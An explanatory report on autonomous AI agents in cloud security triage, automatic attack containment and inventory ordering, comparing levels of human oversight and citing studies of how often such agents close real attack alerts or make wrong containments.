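# Autonomous AI agents in cloud security and inventory management

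## What these agents do and what minimal oversight means

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by repeatedly reading data, choosing an action with an AI model and carrying it out through tools, such as a cloud provider's control interface or a company's purchasing system. In cloud security, companies use agents to protect the computing systems they rent from cloud providers. An agent may dismiss a warning as harmless, lock a user's account or change a setting that is exposing data. In inventory management, an agent may decide how much stock to buy, choose a supplier and send the order. Some firms let agents take these actions without anyone approving each one.

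Three kinds of system do this work, often inside a single product. Rule-based automation follows instructions that a person wrote in advance. A trained statistical model learns from past records to produce a number or a label, such as next week's sales or the probability that a login is fraudulent. It takes no action by itself. A language-model agent uses the kind of model that powers chatbots to read text and records and choose the next step. Microsoft's *What is agentic AI in cybersecurity?* makes nearly the same distinction between scripted "playbooks", predictive models and agents that plan multi-step tasks.

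### A fixed rule and an agent in the cloud

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), stores customers' files in containers called buckets. Customers can make a bucket public, and doing so by mistake may expose private files such as payroll records to anyone on the internet. AWS offers a ready-made rule, *s3-bucket-public-read-prohibited*, that checks for public buckets. According to AWS, the rule examines a master setting that blocks public access, the bucket's policy (a document of permissions) and its access control list (a simpler list of who may read and write), and each check takes milliseconds. The result is a finding, which is a report that a cloud resource has a weakness. An alert is a signal that an attack may be under way, triggered for example by a user logging in from two countries within an hour.

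An AWS tutorial attaches a script to this rule. The script runs under an access role, which is a named set of permissions, and the cloud provider refuses any request outside them. This role lets the script read access lists and policies, rewrite any bucket's access list, send notifications and keep a log. When the rule reports an open access list, the script makes it private without human approval. If the problem is in the policy, the script only notifies a person, because overwriting a policy may cut off users who need the files.

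The script treats every open access list alike, but some buckets are open on purpose because they hold the images and pages of a public website. Closing one of those breaks a production system, one that customers or staff are using. AWS warns that the tutorial assumes no bucket should be public, and in *Securing your Amazon S3 buckets* it tells administrators to look for hosted websites before they block public access across an account. The problem is common. *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) cites a controlled study of more than 1,000 buckets in which over 80% of the default public-access warnings were false positives. In the paper's own data, each of 599 vendor rules assigned the same severity to all its findings, whatever the resource.

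An agent works in a loop of reading, deciding, acting and checking:

1. It reads the bucket's settings, the names of its files and any record of a website that draws on them.
2. It decides whether the exposure serves a purpose.
3. It acts, by closing the bucket, leaving it open or referring the case to a person.
4. It checks the result, for instance by reading the setting again and loading the website, and goes round once more if something is wrong.

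Microsoft divides the loop into five steps and calls the last one learning. This step only requires that the result of one round be used in the next, and the model itself need not change.

An agent must distinguish necessary exposure from accidental exposure. A test item in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of checklists for grading the output of language models, describes one public container that holds payroll files and another, named "cdn", that holds website content. A correct report rates the first as the most severe problem and does not flag the second. *JAF* (2026), which describes an agent system for sorting cloud misconfigurations, finds that making this distinction requires knowledge of both how the software behaves and the environment around it. The agent must also judge evidence soundly. Goldberg and Engelberg instruct theirs not to treat an empty search result as a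 sign of safety, since the data may never have been collected. They also tell it not to count encryption in storage as protection for a public bucket, since anyone allowed to read the bucket receives the files decrypted.

The fixed rule's one advantage is that it makes the same mistake every time, so an administrator can find it in a test and write an exception. An agent that judges each bucket separately can misjudge one in a way that no test covered.

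### A fixed rule and an agent in the stockroom

Suppose a shop sells 50 units of a product a day, and its supplier has a lead time of eight days, meaning it delivers eight days after an order. The shop orders 500 units whenever stock on hand plus in-transit stock (goods ordered but not yet received) falls to 450. Normally, 50 units are still on the shelf when the delivery arrives.

If the supplier goes bankrupt just after the order goes out, the rule still counts the 500 units as on their way. After nine days the shop has none left to sell, which is called a stockout. Sales stop, so the total stays at 500, above the trigger of 450, and the rule won't reorder until somebody deletes the unfilled order from the records.

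An agent that reads the supplier's bankruptcy notice can match it to the open order, remove the 500 units from expected deliveries, calculate that nine days of stock remain and look for a supplier who can deliver sooner. It then has to decide how much to order. A larger order makes another stockout less likely but raises the holding cost, the cost of storage, spoilage and money tied up in unsold goods.

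Some commercial products do the first half of this. Microsoft's *From intelligence to impact* (2026) describes a Procurement Agent that takes in a supplier's delay notice, matches it to the purchase order and summarises the effect on inventory, sales orders and production. A programmer could write a rule for cancelled orders too, but the agent is more useful when the news arrives as an ordinary email or when nobody foresaw the event.

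The word "agent" on a product page does not show what kind of system the product uses. Peak's *Replenishment Agent*, a page from an inventory software vendor, advertises orders that go out as soon as stock drops below a threshold, adjusted to the demand at each location. A fixed rule can trigger the orders, and a statistical forecast can adjust them to demand.

### Authority and autonomy

An agent's authority is what its access rights and spending limits allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it uses that authority without a person deciding. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from AWS, makes the same distinction but calls authority "agency". It notes that an agent may have permission for many actions and still need human approval for each.

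The reverse combination also exists. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, gives the example of a fraud-detection agent that searches millions of transactions a day on its own initiative but cannot block a single payment. Huang's complaint about the AWS matrix is that its four levels raise authority and autonomy together, which leaves no clear place for such an agent. (He also uses "agency" for what AWS calls autonomy, so the word is unreliable across sources.)

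The people who deploy an agent choose how much autonomy it has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that designers can set autonomy separately from capability, and define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also uses five levels, the highest for agents that delegate part of their authority to other agents. Four levels are enough to describe the arrangements in cloud security and inventory management. The examples below come from Microsoft, Huang and Peak's *Reorder Agent*, which describes a product that negotiates with suppliers and places orders.

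| Arrangement | What the agent does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Drafts a summary or proposal | Decides and acts | Microsoft's agent summarises a supplier's delay |
| Approval before action | Prepares an action and waits | Accepts or refuses each one | Huang's configuration agent changes a production system |
| Action within limits | Acts alone inside set bounds | Handles the exceptions | Peak's agent places orders inside its "guardrails" |
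| Review after action | Acts alone | Checks the record later | Huang's incident-response agent isolates part of a network |

Peak's entry is based on the vendor's own description, and Huang does not name the organisations that his two agents belong to. An agent can also move along the scale. Huang's incident-response agent at first investigated threats while people carried out the response, and it reached the last row after 18 months. It returns to closer supervision if its confidence score falls below 85%.

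High autonomy does not require intelligence. The AWS bucket script contains no AI model, yet it rewrites access lists with nobody's approval.

### Why autonomy depends on the kind of action

A purchasing agent may look up stock levels thousands of times a day, save draft orders, send some of them to suppliers and delete old supplier records. If a firm set one level of autonomy for all its actions, the agent would either wait for approval at every lookup or delete records unsupervised. The firm can avoid both problems by setting autonomy separately for each kind of action.

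Reading changes nothing in the system, but an agent with wide access can gather confidential data and reveal it. Reversible changes, such as disabling an account or saving an order as a draft, are easy to undo. Spending commits the firm to an outside party. Deletion may be permanent if no backup exists.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank drafts and pending records below payments and final submissions, which are much harder to undo. They stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A manager's approval of a deletion can't restore the files, but reviewing the request beforehand can catch a mistake, though it takes the manager's time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats whether to require review as a separate decision for each class of task, balancing the expected harm from the agent's errors against the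 cost of reviewing its work.

That balance may favour requiring approval for the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using the company's Claude models and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would interrupt few actions. The figure is a rough guide here, because Claude classified the actions and about half of them were software engineering.

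How much oversight an action needs also depends on where it happens. Huang's configuration agent changes test systems by itself but waits for a person before changing production systems. The same command has a much larger blast radius (everything it can damage if it is wrong) in production, where customers depend on the system.

### What "minimal oversight" covers

Microsoft defines agentic AI in cybersecurity as agents that find, investigate and counter threats "with minimal human intervention", but on the same page it describes analysts approving high-risk responses. AWS lists "minimal human oversight" during execution as a feature of its most autonomous category, but also says it is critical that people keep supervising and can step in.

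"Minimal oversight" can describe quite different arrangements. A retailer could claim it if a buyer sees only the orders above a spending limit and can stop an unusually large one before it is sent. A security team could also claim it if someone reads the agent's log once a week, after every action has taken effect. Firms also differ in how the work starts. In AWS's third category, a person starts the agent and it finishes alone, while in the fourth, the agent starts by itself when something changes in its surroundings. A claim of minimal oversight means little unless the firm says which actions it covers, what limits apply and when a person checks them.

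### How errors differ between the two fields

A wrong cloud action can do damage within seconds. If an agent blocks access to the storage bucket behind a website, every visitor immediately gets broken pages. A wrong stock order is sent just as fast, but its effects can take days to appear. The shop described above still had enough on the shelf to sell for nine days.

An agent's actions are often easier to reverse in the cloud than in inventory management, at least in theory. An administrator can reopen the bucket in a minute, but that does not restore the sales lost while it was closed. Nobody can recall data that strangers copied while a bucket was open. A buyer can usually cancel an order until the supplier has made or shipped the goods. After that, the firm must store them, discount them or negotiate a return.

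The time it takes to discover an error also differs, and it varies more in cloud security. Users complain within minutes if an agent breaks a website, but if it wrongly dismisses an alert, nothing reveals the mistake and the attacker continues unseen. In inventory management, the earliest evidence comes at the end of the lead time, when the order arrives. An agent that orders daily with an eight-day lead time will have placed seven more orders by then. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because either a poor order or an unlucky week of sales can leave a shelf empty.

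Errors in both fields can harm people outside the firm. Cloud errors can affect customers who depend on a service and anyone whose personal data it holds. Ordering errors can leave customers with nothing to buy, or lead suppliers to hire staff or buy materials for orders that should never have gone out.

These differences change the case for removing human approval. Huang argues that security incidents need a response in under a second, and that waiting for a person could let the attacker finish. This argument is strongest for containment, which means cutting off an account, machine or address during an attack, and much weaker for a storage bucket that has been open for months. Delay matters less in purchasing, where a buyer who takes four hours to approve an order adds about 2% to an eight-day lead time. The pressure to remove approval there comes from volume. A retailer with 10,000 products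 in 100 shops has a million stock levels to watch, and no team of buyers can approve an order for each.

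## How agents judge cloud security alerts and findings

The number of alerts also pushes security teams to hand work to agents. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts in large security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch for attacks, process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that only a negligible fraction lead to confirmed break-ins. Triage means deciding which alerts and findings are real and urgent, and which the team can close. The team might never look at a closed alert again, so most of the risk lies in the alerts the agent closes.

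### From alert to verdict

An alert contains little more than the rule that fired, the time, and the account or machine concerned. Suppose it reports that an employee's account logged in from two countries within an hour. The agent pulls the sign-in logs, the account's settings and a list of the employee's usual devices. It hypothesizes that someone has stolen the password and searches for the evidence this would leave, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a new access key created soon afterwards. If the second login came through the company's own network gateway abroad, the agent can close the alert as harmless. If an unknown device logged in and created a key, the agent escalates the case to an analyst.

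A finding goes through the same steps, but the evidence is mostly settings and connections. Goldberg and Engelberg describe how their agent handles one. A vendor's tool has flagged a security group (a set of rules about which network traffic may reach a machine) because its rules allow traffic from anywhere on the internet to an administrative port, and has graded the finding HIGH. The agent hypothesizes that an outside attacker can reach a service through that port. One query shows that only load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over several machines, use the group. A second query traces their connections and shows that they are all internal, with no path from the internet. An outsider can't get in this way, but someone already inside the network could, so the agent lowers the grade to MEDIUM and keeps the finding open. If it had run out of budget before reaching a conclusion, it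 would have kept the vendor's grade.

The vendor's rule gives every open administrative port the same severity because the rule's author can't know whether anything is behind a particular port. In the authors' other worked example, the agent lowered a HIGH finding about a vulnerable software package by one level because the service containing the package was switched off. In a different environment, where the service was running and using the package, the agent raised a finding from the same rule to CRITICAL.

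Of 138 rules, 62 produced some findings whose severity the agent lowered and others whose severity it raised. For 57 of those 62, both happened within a single environment. A company therefore can't solve the problem by choosing its own severity for each rule. If it works through its findings in the vendor's order, it will spend time on switched-off services while live exposures with the same severity wait.

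### The Sola Security study

Goldberg and Engelberg of Sola Security built an agent and, in an October 2026 study, tested it on 9,967 findings that two commercial cloud security platforms had graded HIGH in eight production environments. The agent changed the grade of 75.1% of the findings, lowering 58.5% and raising 16.6%.

For 4,772 of the regraded findings, the deciding fact was the kind the authors could look up directly from the cloud provider. About two thirds of these findings ended at MEDIUM and a fifth at CRITICAL, with the rest at LOW or informational. The most common reason for a verdict, at 32.3%, was that the resource was inert, for example because nothing used it. Another 25.4% were decided because the resource was unreachable from the internet, and 19.4% because a public exposure proved to be real. In 49.0% of the wider set of 7,243 verdicts with a recovered record of the investigation,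 the deciding evidence lay outside the flagged resource, so a tool that reads only that resource would not have had it.

The agent needs more evidence to raise a finding's grade than to lower it. It can lower the grade after observing one property that offsets the weakness, but to raise it, the agent must find positive evidence that the weakness is worse in this environment and check that no firewall or similar guard stands in front of it. This limits false urgency, which is sensible when a queue already holds thousands of HIGH findings. However, it also makes the agent more likely to underrate a finding than to overrate it, and underrating is more dangerous because a real exposure wrongly marked LOW may wait for months. The agent reuses its earlier result while a finding's inputs stay the same, so such a mistake could persist.

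The researchers checked the agent's facts by running read-only queries against live AWS accounts, bypassing the agent's own map of the environment. Where a query could conclusively test the fact that decided a verdict, that fact matched the live system for 99.4% of verdicts. The match rate was 97.3% across all findings the queries could read, and 81.8% if every unchecked finding counts as an error. The last figure is a lower bound, since many of the unchecked facts may well be right. The check covered one of the two platforms and five resource types.

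An agent can grade a finding wrongly even when the facts it cites are correct. In the security group example, the query would confirm that the load balancers are internal even if the agent had overlooked a second route from the internet to the same machines, and MEDIUM would then be too low. The study did not measure how often the agent overlooked a deciding fact, and it had no incident records to show whether attackers were more likely to exploit the findings the agent raised. Help Net Security's *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks* also notes that the study did not establish whether the new grades were right.

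### Google's triage agent

Google's Triage and Investigation agent, part of Google Security Operations, works on alerts. Google Cloud introduced the agent in April 2025, planned a preview for selected customers that spring, and later opened a public preview. By June 2026 the agent was generally available, according to *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, by Google executives Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026).

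Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how the agent investigates an alert. By default, the agent starts five minutes after an alert so that late log entries can arrive. It first reads the alert's details and stops if it classes the alert as low risk. Otherwise, it compares file fingerprints, addresses and domains with Google's records of known threats, looks up when the organisation first saw them, and reconstructs the chain of programs that led to the suspicious action. It then plans further searches to fill the gaps. Finally, it gives a verdict of true or false positive, with a confidence level and an explanation. The agent can read activity logs from AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

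Customers decide what happens after the agent judges an alert. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, a guide to building the agent into automated workflows, gives an example in which the software automatically closes an alert when the agent is highly confident that it is a false positive. Low or medium confidence sends the alert to an analyst, and a true positive leads to steps such as isolating a machine. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* describes the same kind of system as keeping a human in the loop for final decisions, but in the example workflow, no human makes the final decision on an alert that the agent confidently dismisses.

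Ramsey and Chakravarty report that the agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute manual analysis to 60 seconds. The 60-second figure excludes the default five-minute wait and doesn't measure whether the verdicts were correct. TechInformed pointed out that Google's post lacks false-positive rates, the range of results across customers and detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval. The post also omits the false-negative rate, the share of real attacks that the agent judged harmless, which a customer needs to know before letting the agent close alerts. Google Cloud's *Monitor Triage and Investigation Agent (TIN) performance with dashboards* describes how customers can view the agent's verdicts, but they can't calculate an error rate until someone checks those verdicts independently.

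### Tests by outside researchers

Researchers have tested other triage agents, mostly ones they built themselves, with results that range from excellent to alarming. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that the test methods often can't be compared, so the percentages alone aren't enough to rank these agents.

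Tsegai and colleagues, from two American universities and Google, replayed four days of recorded company logs that included a multi-stage attack. They gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack, to five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each agent had to find its own evidence. The best design was also the simplest, making a few searches and then answering. It wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst design wrongly closed 70.2%. When agents reviewed their own answers, they mostly made them worse. In one design, the review corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

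The agents' records suggest that empty search results led them to dismiss attacks. When none of an agent's searches returned anything, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour, but none of the five designs had a safeguard like Goldberg and Engelberg's instruction on empty searches.

The researchers then built a stricter design on the same model. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. They can close an alert only if they have positive evidence that it is harmless or have searched thoroughly enough. This design missed 3.1% of attack alerts and cost about 11 cents per alert. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught as many attacks as all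 three, although it raised more false alarms, so the debate may matter less than how the evidence is gathered.

Its evidence rule is the reverse of Sola's, which makes raising a grade harder than lowering it. The difference makes sense if an alert may be an attack in progress, while a finding usually describes a weakness that nobody has used yet. Sola's rule would be a poor choice for an agent that closes findings outright. The test was narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for directories and weak points. On a second recorded attack with more varied methods, the strict design still caught 95% of the attack alerts, but there were only about 20 of them.

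Newer models can still dismiss real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large technology company in which conventional detection software had already found 39 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 then triaged the alerts and removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks. A smaller Gemini model did the same for 17 of them.

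Canale got much better results by improving the detection software and limiting which alerts the model could close. A fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. In three simulated runs, Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 detected attacks that depended on its verdict, but it missed four attacks in three fresh runs. Canale treats the simulation's positive results as best cases because every log was present and complete.

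Google's example workflow also uses a confidence threshold, but a threshold helps only if the model's confidence scores are lower when it is wrong. The small models that Canale trained for triage gave a confidence score of 90% with every answer, so the threshold blocked none of their closures.

Other tests found the opposite error. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave models the relevant logs and asked whether they showed an attack. On one public dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless log segments as malicious and GPT-5 flagged 12, while both caught all five attacks. Unusual file names and bursts of activity seemed to trigger the false alarms. The set-up may explain much of the contrast with Tsegai and colleagues. A model given a page of logs can nearly always find something odd in it,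 whereas an agent that has to search may find nothing and conclude that there was no attack.

Excess suspicion also appeared in a working security centre. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports seven outright disagreements between an agent and the analysts. In all seven, the agent judged the alert malicious and the analyst judged it benign. Six were judgment calls. In the seventh, the alert's reference notes linked to a known piece of malware as background, and the agent reported that malware as if it were on the machine.

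Some agents can also answer "uncertain". In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), fewer than 1% of runs on harmless cases ended in a malicious verdict, though some models tended to answer "uncertain". These answers create extra manual work, which the paper accepts as better than calling an attack harmless.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts using a commercial agent, Dropzone AI, worked 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately in simulated investigations. Because the study tested analysts assisted by the agent, it doesn't show how the agent would perform if it closed alerts alone.

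### Why rare attacks distort the numbers

Real attacks are much rarer in daily work than in most of these tests, so an agent with a low error rate can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, and an agent catches 96% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts. It would flag 48 attacks and 199 harmless alerts, so about 80% of its alarms would be false.

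| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Harmless alerts | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 247 | 9,753 | 10,000 |

The analysts now read 247 alerts instead of 10,000. Only 48 of these, or 19%, are real, because harmless alerts are so numerous that the 2% the agent gets wrong outnumber all the attacks four to one. The agent has also dismissed two attacks without anyone seeing the decision.

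In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of the alerts came from an attack, and about 95% of the strict design's escalations were correct. If only 50 of 10,000 alerts came from attacks and the error rates stayed the same, about 29% of its escalations would be correct. The best of the five simpler designs would close about 20 of those 50 alerts without escalating them.

Overall accuracy can be high even when an agent misses real attacks. An agent that closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would be right 99.5% of the time. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 97.1% of 35 alerts correctly but missed one of the five real attacks. Closing all 35 alerts would have been 86% accurate.

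### Why silent closure is hard to notice

When an agent wrongly raises an alert, an analyst finds the mistake, closes the alert and may complain about the agent. When the agent wrongly closes an alert, no analyst sees it, and the record shows a finished case with a plausible explanation, much like the thousands of correct closures around it. The team may learn of the error only when the attacker does visible damage or an outsider reports stolen data, and by then it may be hard to trace the loss back to one closed alert. A team that judges its agent by complaints will therefore have a fair idea of how often it raises false alarms but almost no idea of how many attacks it misses. The team may even respond to the complaints by making the agent close alerts more readily.

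One attack often sets off several alerts, so the team can still catch it if an agent closes one of them. In Canale's first three runs with the fixed policy, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but every one of those attacks still had another alert open. If an attack triggers only one alert and the agent closes it, the team could miss the attack.

The team can also recheck a random sample of closed alerts, but rare errors are hard to find that way. In the example above, rechecking 500 of the 9,753 closed alerts gives about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two missed attacks. For a 50% chance, the analysts would have to recheck about 2,900, nearly twelve times the number the agent escalated to them.

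## How agents stop attacks and repair cloud systems

When a security team judges an alert to be real, it has to stop the attacker. It also has to change the system to remove any weakness it confirms, a step called remediation. Software can now do both without human approval.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender is a suite of security products that monitors a company's computers, accounts and email. Its automatic attack disruption feature cuts off accounts and machines during an attack without human approval. Microsoft says the feature first combines signals from different products into one incident, then identifies the accounts and machines the attacker is using, and finally cuts them off.

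Suppose an employee types her password into a fake login page. The email records show a suspicious message, the sign-in log shows a login from an unfamiliar address, and an hour later her laptop runs a program that collects stored passwords. Each event might have an innocent explanation, but the three together probably don't. Defender can respond in several ways:

- Disabling the account in the company's directory, its central list of users, stops anyone from logging in with it.
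- Containing the user is milder. Protected computers refuse connections from the account, but the account itself stays active.
- Containing a device makes other protected computers refuse to communicate with it. This works even if the suspicious machine doesn't run Microsoft's software.
- Isolating a device cuts the machine itself off from the network.

Much of this is machine-learned automation. Microsoft lists graph models (which represent links, for example between accounts and machines), boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models. These models recognise an attack and help select a response from a fixed set. The software is an agent in the broad sense, but no chatbot-style model plans the investigation step by step. Microsoft (2025) announced its language-model agents under a separate heading. Those agents triage reports, search for missed threats and write briefings.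 Attack disruption has been on the market since at least 2023.

### Isolating a device in 128 seconds

Device isolation is the newest of these responses. Microsoft was still previewing it in May 2026, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Microsoft explains that malicious code already running on a machine can keep working after an account is disabled. Isolation blocks the machine's traffic but keeps its connection to Microsoft's security services, so analysts can still examine it. The feature covers only workstations and releases them after a set time unless staff do so earlier.

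Microsoft's example comes from QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detectors flagged suspicious commands on an employee's computer at 09:23:20. The software selected isolation as the response at 09:25:02 and finished isolating the computer at 09:25:28. The whole process took 128 seconds, with 102 spent selecting the response and 26 carrying it out. QNET's analysts did nothing until the computer was isolated, then took over.

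The 128 seconds are measured from the first alert, not from the break-in. In Microsoft's timeline, the employee opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had most of an hour on the machine before any detector reacted, and faster containment would not have shortened that delay.

Two minutes may also be too long for some attacks. deSouza (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writes that the time for the hand-off between the first and second stages of an attack has fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds. He is an executive at Google Cloud, which sells security products, and he doesn't explain how these times were measured. Even so, a human analyst who needs half an hour to investigate an alert would be much further behind the attack than the software would.

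### Extending containment to AWS

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that attack disruption would also use data from AWS, and its documentation still lists this as a preview. The customer first has to send its AWS activity logs to Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and searches security logs. Microsoft's *Disrupt AWS attacks automatically in Microsoft Sentinel* (eyalh, 2026) describes two situations that the software handles.

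When an attacker steals an employee's Microsoft account and uses it to take on an access role in AWS, Defender disables the Microsoft account and ends its session. It also applies a deny policy in AWS, which blocks further requests from the attacker's session. Without that policy, the AWS session could stay open until it expired, even with the Microsoft account disabled. When the stolen account exists only in AWS, Defender uses only the deny policy.

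The post describes an incident in which an attacker, after a phishing campaign, logged in with a stolen account and took on a powerful role named AWSAdminRole. Defender disabled both the account and the role. The attacker then tried a second AWS account, created earlier as a back door, and Defender disabled that too. A language-model agent only raised an additional alert, with a written explanation of the suspicious behaviour, and did not disable the accounts or the role.

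Disabling a role can affect more people than disabling an account, because several administrators may share one role, and some of them may need it to deal with the attack.

### What the 99% figure measures

Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of at least 99% for containment, meaning that at least 99% of its detectors' hits turn out to be real attacks (their precision). It classifies hits as right or wrong using machine-learning models, evidence from its other products and the judgment of its experts. Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, so it can check their hits before they can trigger anything, and then releases them gradually.

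Even at 99% precision, about 10 in every 1,000 containments are wrong. Precision also doesn't count the attacks that detectors miss, so a detector that fired only in the most blatant cases could have perfect precision and still let most attacks through.

Precision accounts for how rare attacks are, unlike the 2% false-alarm rate in the triage example. But Microsoft calculates it from production data overall, and it may be lower for an individual customer. If a company has few attacks and its administrators often use the same remote-control tools as intruders, more than 1% of its containments could be mistaken.

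The software may also disable the wrong account when the detector has correctly identified an attack. The employee who uses that account is locked out just as she would be in a false alarm, but a measure of whether detected attacks are real would count the detection as a success.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, describe leading products for protecting company computers as black boxes that make vendor-specific decisions. They say AI components increasingly replace the rules that customers used to set.

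### When acting at once is worthwhile

Whether 99% is good enough depends on what the software is about to cut off. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the cost of a wrong containment, and *L* the loss the company avoids by acting now instead of waiting for a person.

If the attack is real, acting at once saves *L*. If it isn't, acting at once costs *C*. The expected saving is therefore *p* × *L* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting at once is worthwhile when

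*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p* × (*C* + *L*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose *L* is $90,000. If wrongly isolating a salesperson's laptop costs $10,000 in lost business, the threshold is 10,000 / 100,000, or 10%. The software should therefore isolate the laptop even when the alarm is probably false, as long as the chance of a real attack is above 10%. Wrongly isolating a central login server stops everyone from working. If that costs $1 million, the threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,090,000, or about 92%.

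| What the software cuts off | Cost if wrong (*C*) | Loss avoided by not waiting (*L*) | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, with no analyst on duty | $10,000 | $90,000 | 10% |
| Laptop, with an analyst ready to respond | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| Login server, cut off completely | $1,000,000 | $90,000 | 92% |
| Login server, with only suspicious connections blocked | $90,000 | $90,000 | 50% |

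The second row shows that the threshold depends on staffing as well as on the machine. Automatic action helps less when an analyst can respond within minutes, so a company might reasonably let the software isolate laptops at night on evidence that it would send to an analyst during the day.

At 99% precision, containing even the login server pays on average. In 1,000 such containments, 990 would save $90,000 each, or $89.1 million in total, and the 10 mistakes would cost $10 million. At 90% precision, the savings would be $81 million and the mistakes would cost $100 million. If a wrong shutdown cost $10 million, perhaps because a hospital's staff could no longer open patient records, containment would pay only above about 99.1% precision, so 99% would not be enough.

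An overall precision of 99% also doesn't guarantee 99% for each kind of target. If the software cut off 990 laptops, two of them by mistake, and 10 login servers, eight of them by mistake, its precision would still be 99%, but it would be wrong about most of the servers. A company needs to know the precision for servers before it lets software cut them off. Microsoft argues that detections on critical systems are actually more likely to be real, because those systems produce fewer harmless events that look suspicious.

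Vendors can also lower the threshold by reducing the cost of mistakes. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that Defender can contain critical machines according to their role, without cutting them off completely. The last row of the table assumes that this reduces the cost of an error to $90,000 and still stops the attack. If the attacker could get around the partial block, *L* would also fall, and the threshold would rise again.

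The same reasoning applies to predictive shielding, a newer part of attack disruption that restricts accounts before anyone has misused them. When an attacker steals passwords from a machine, Microsoft restricts the powerful accounts it estimates were exposed there. The theft may be nearly certain, but the attacker is much less likely to use any particular account. Restricting it may still be worthwhile, because an administrator's account can give an attacker control of every other account in the organisation, which makes *L* very large.

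Microsoft's example is an attack on a public-sector organisation that began in June 2025. Each time Defender blocked an account the attacker was abusing, the attacker switched to another stolen one. Microsoft turned on predictive shielding partway through the attack, and the feature restricted one of the organisation's most powerful accounts before the attacker used it. The attack ended on 28 July. The attacker might have given up anyway after weeks of blocked accounts. One case chosen by the vendor also can't show how often shielding locks out people whose accounts were never in danger.

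### Defaults, exclusions and reversal

Many companies may be using attack disruption without having chosen to. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) reported that the version for individual computers was on by default. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, a customer who wants to opt out altogether has to open a support case and explain why. After opting out, the customer still receives the alerts, but the software takes no action.

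A less drastic option is to exclude particular accounts, groups of devices or network addresses. Microsoft advises against this because an attacker who has stolen an excluded account can keep using it.

The device settings are easy to misread. Under the level called "Semi - require approval for all folders", ordinary repairs to a machine need approval, but Microsoft states that attack disruption can still act without it. To stop attack disruption for a group of devices, an administrator has to choose "No automated response", which also switches off other automated investigation. No device setting keeps attack disruption on but requires approval before it acts.

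Staff mainly review the software's actions after it takes them. The incident page lists what the software did, and staff can re-enable an account or release a device from there. Microsoft warns them to finish investigating first, since releasing a device too early could let the attacker back in. Other automation can also restore access too early, such as a daily script that checks that all current employees have working accounts and may re-enable a stolen one in the middle of an attack.

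Staff also need to know when the software has acted. CSO Online recounts a spring 2025 incident in which an employee entered a password on a malicious website. Within minutes, Defender correctly contained the threat by disabling the account, forcing a password reset and restricting logins on several devices. The analysts didn't know these changes were automatic and mistook them for signs of a spreading attack. They called in the security leadership before anyone worked out what had happened.

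*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that false attack signals can cause automatic containment to disrupt the company it is supposed to protect. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper to CSO Online, but advised customers to keep attack disruption on and to exclude specific users, devices or addresses where their operations require it. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, said companies should tune and test these tools like any other automation.

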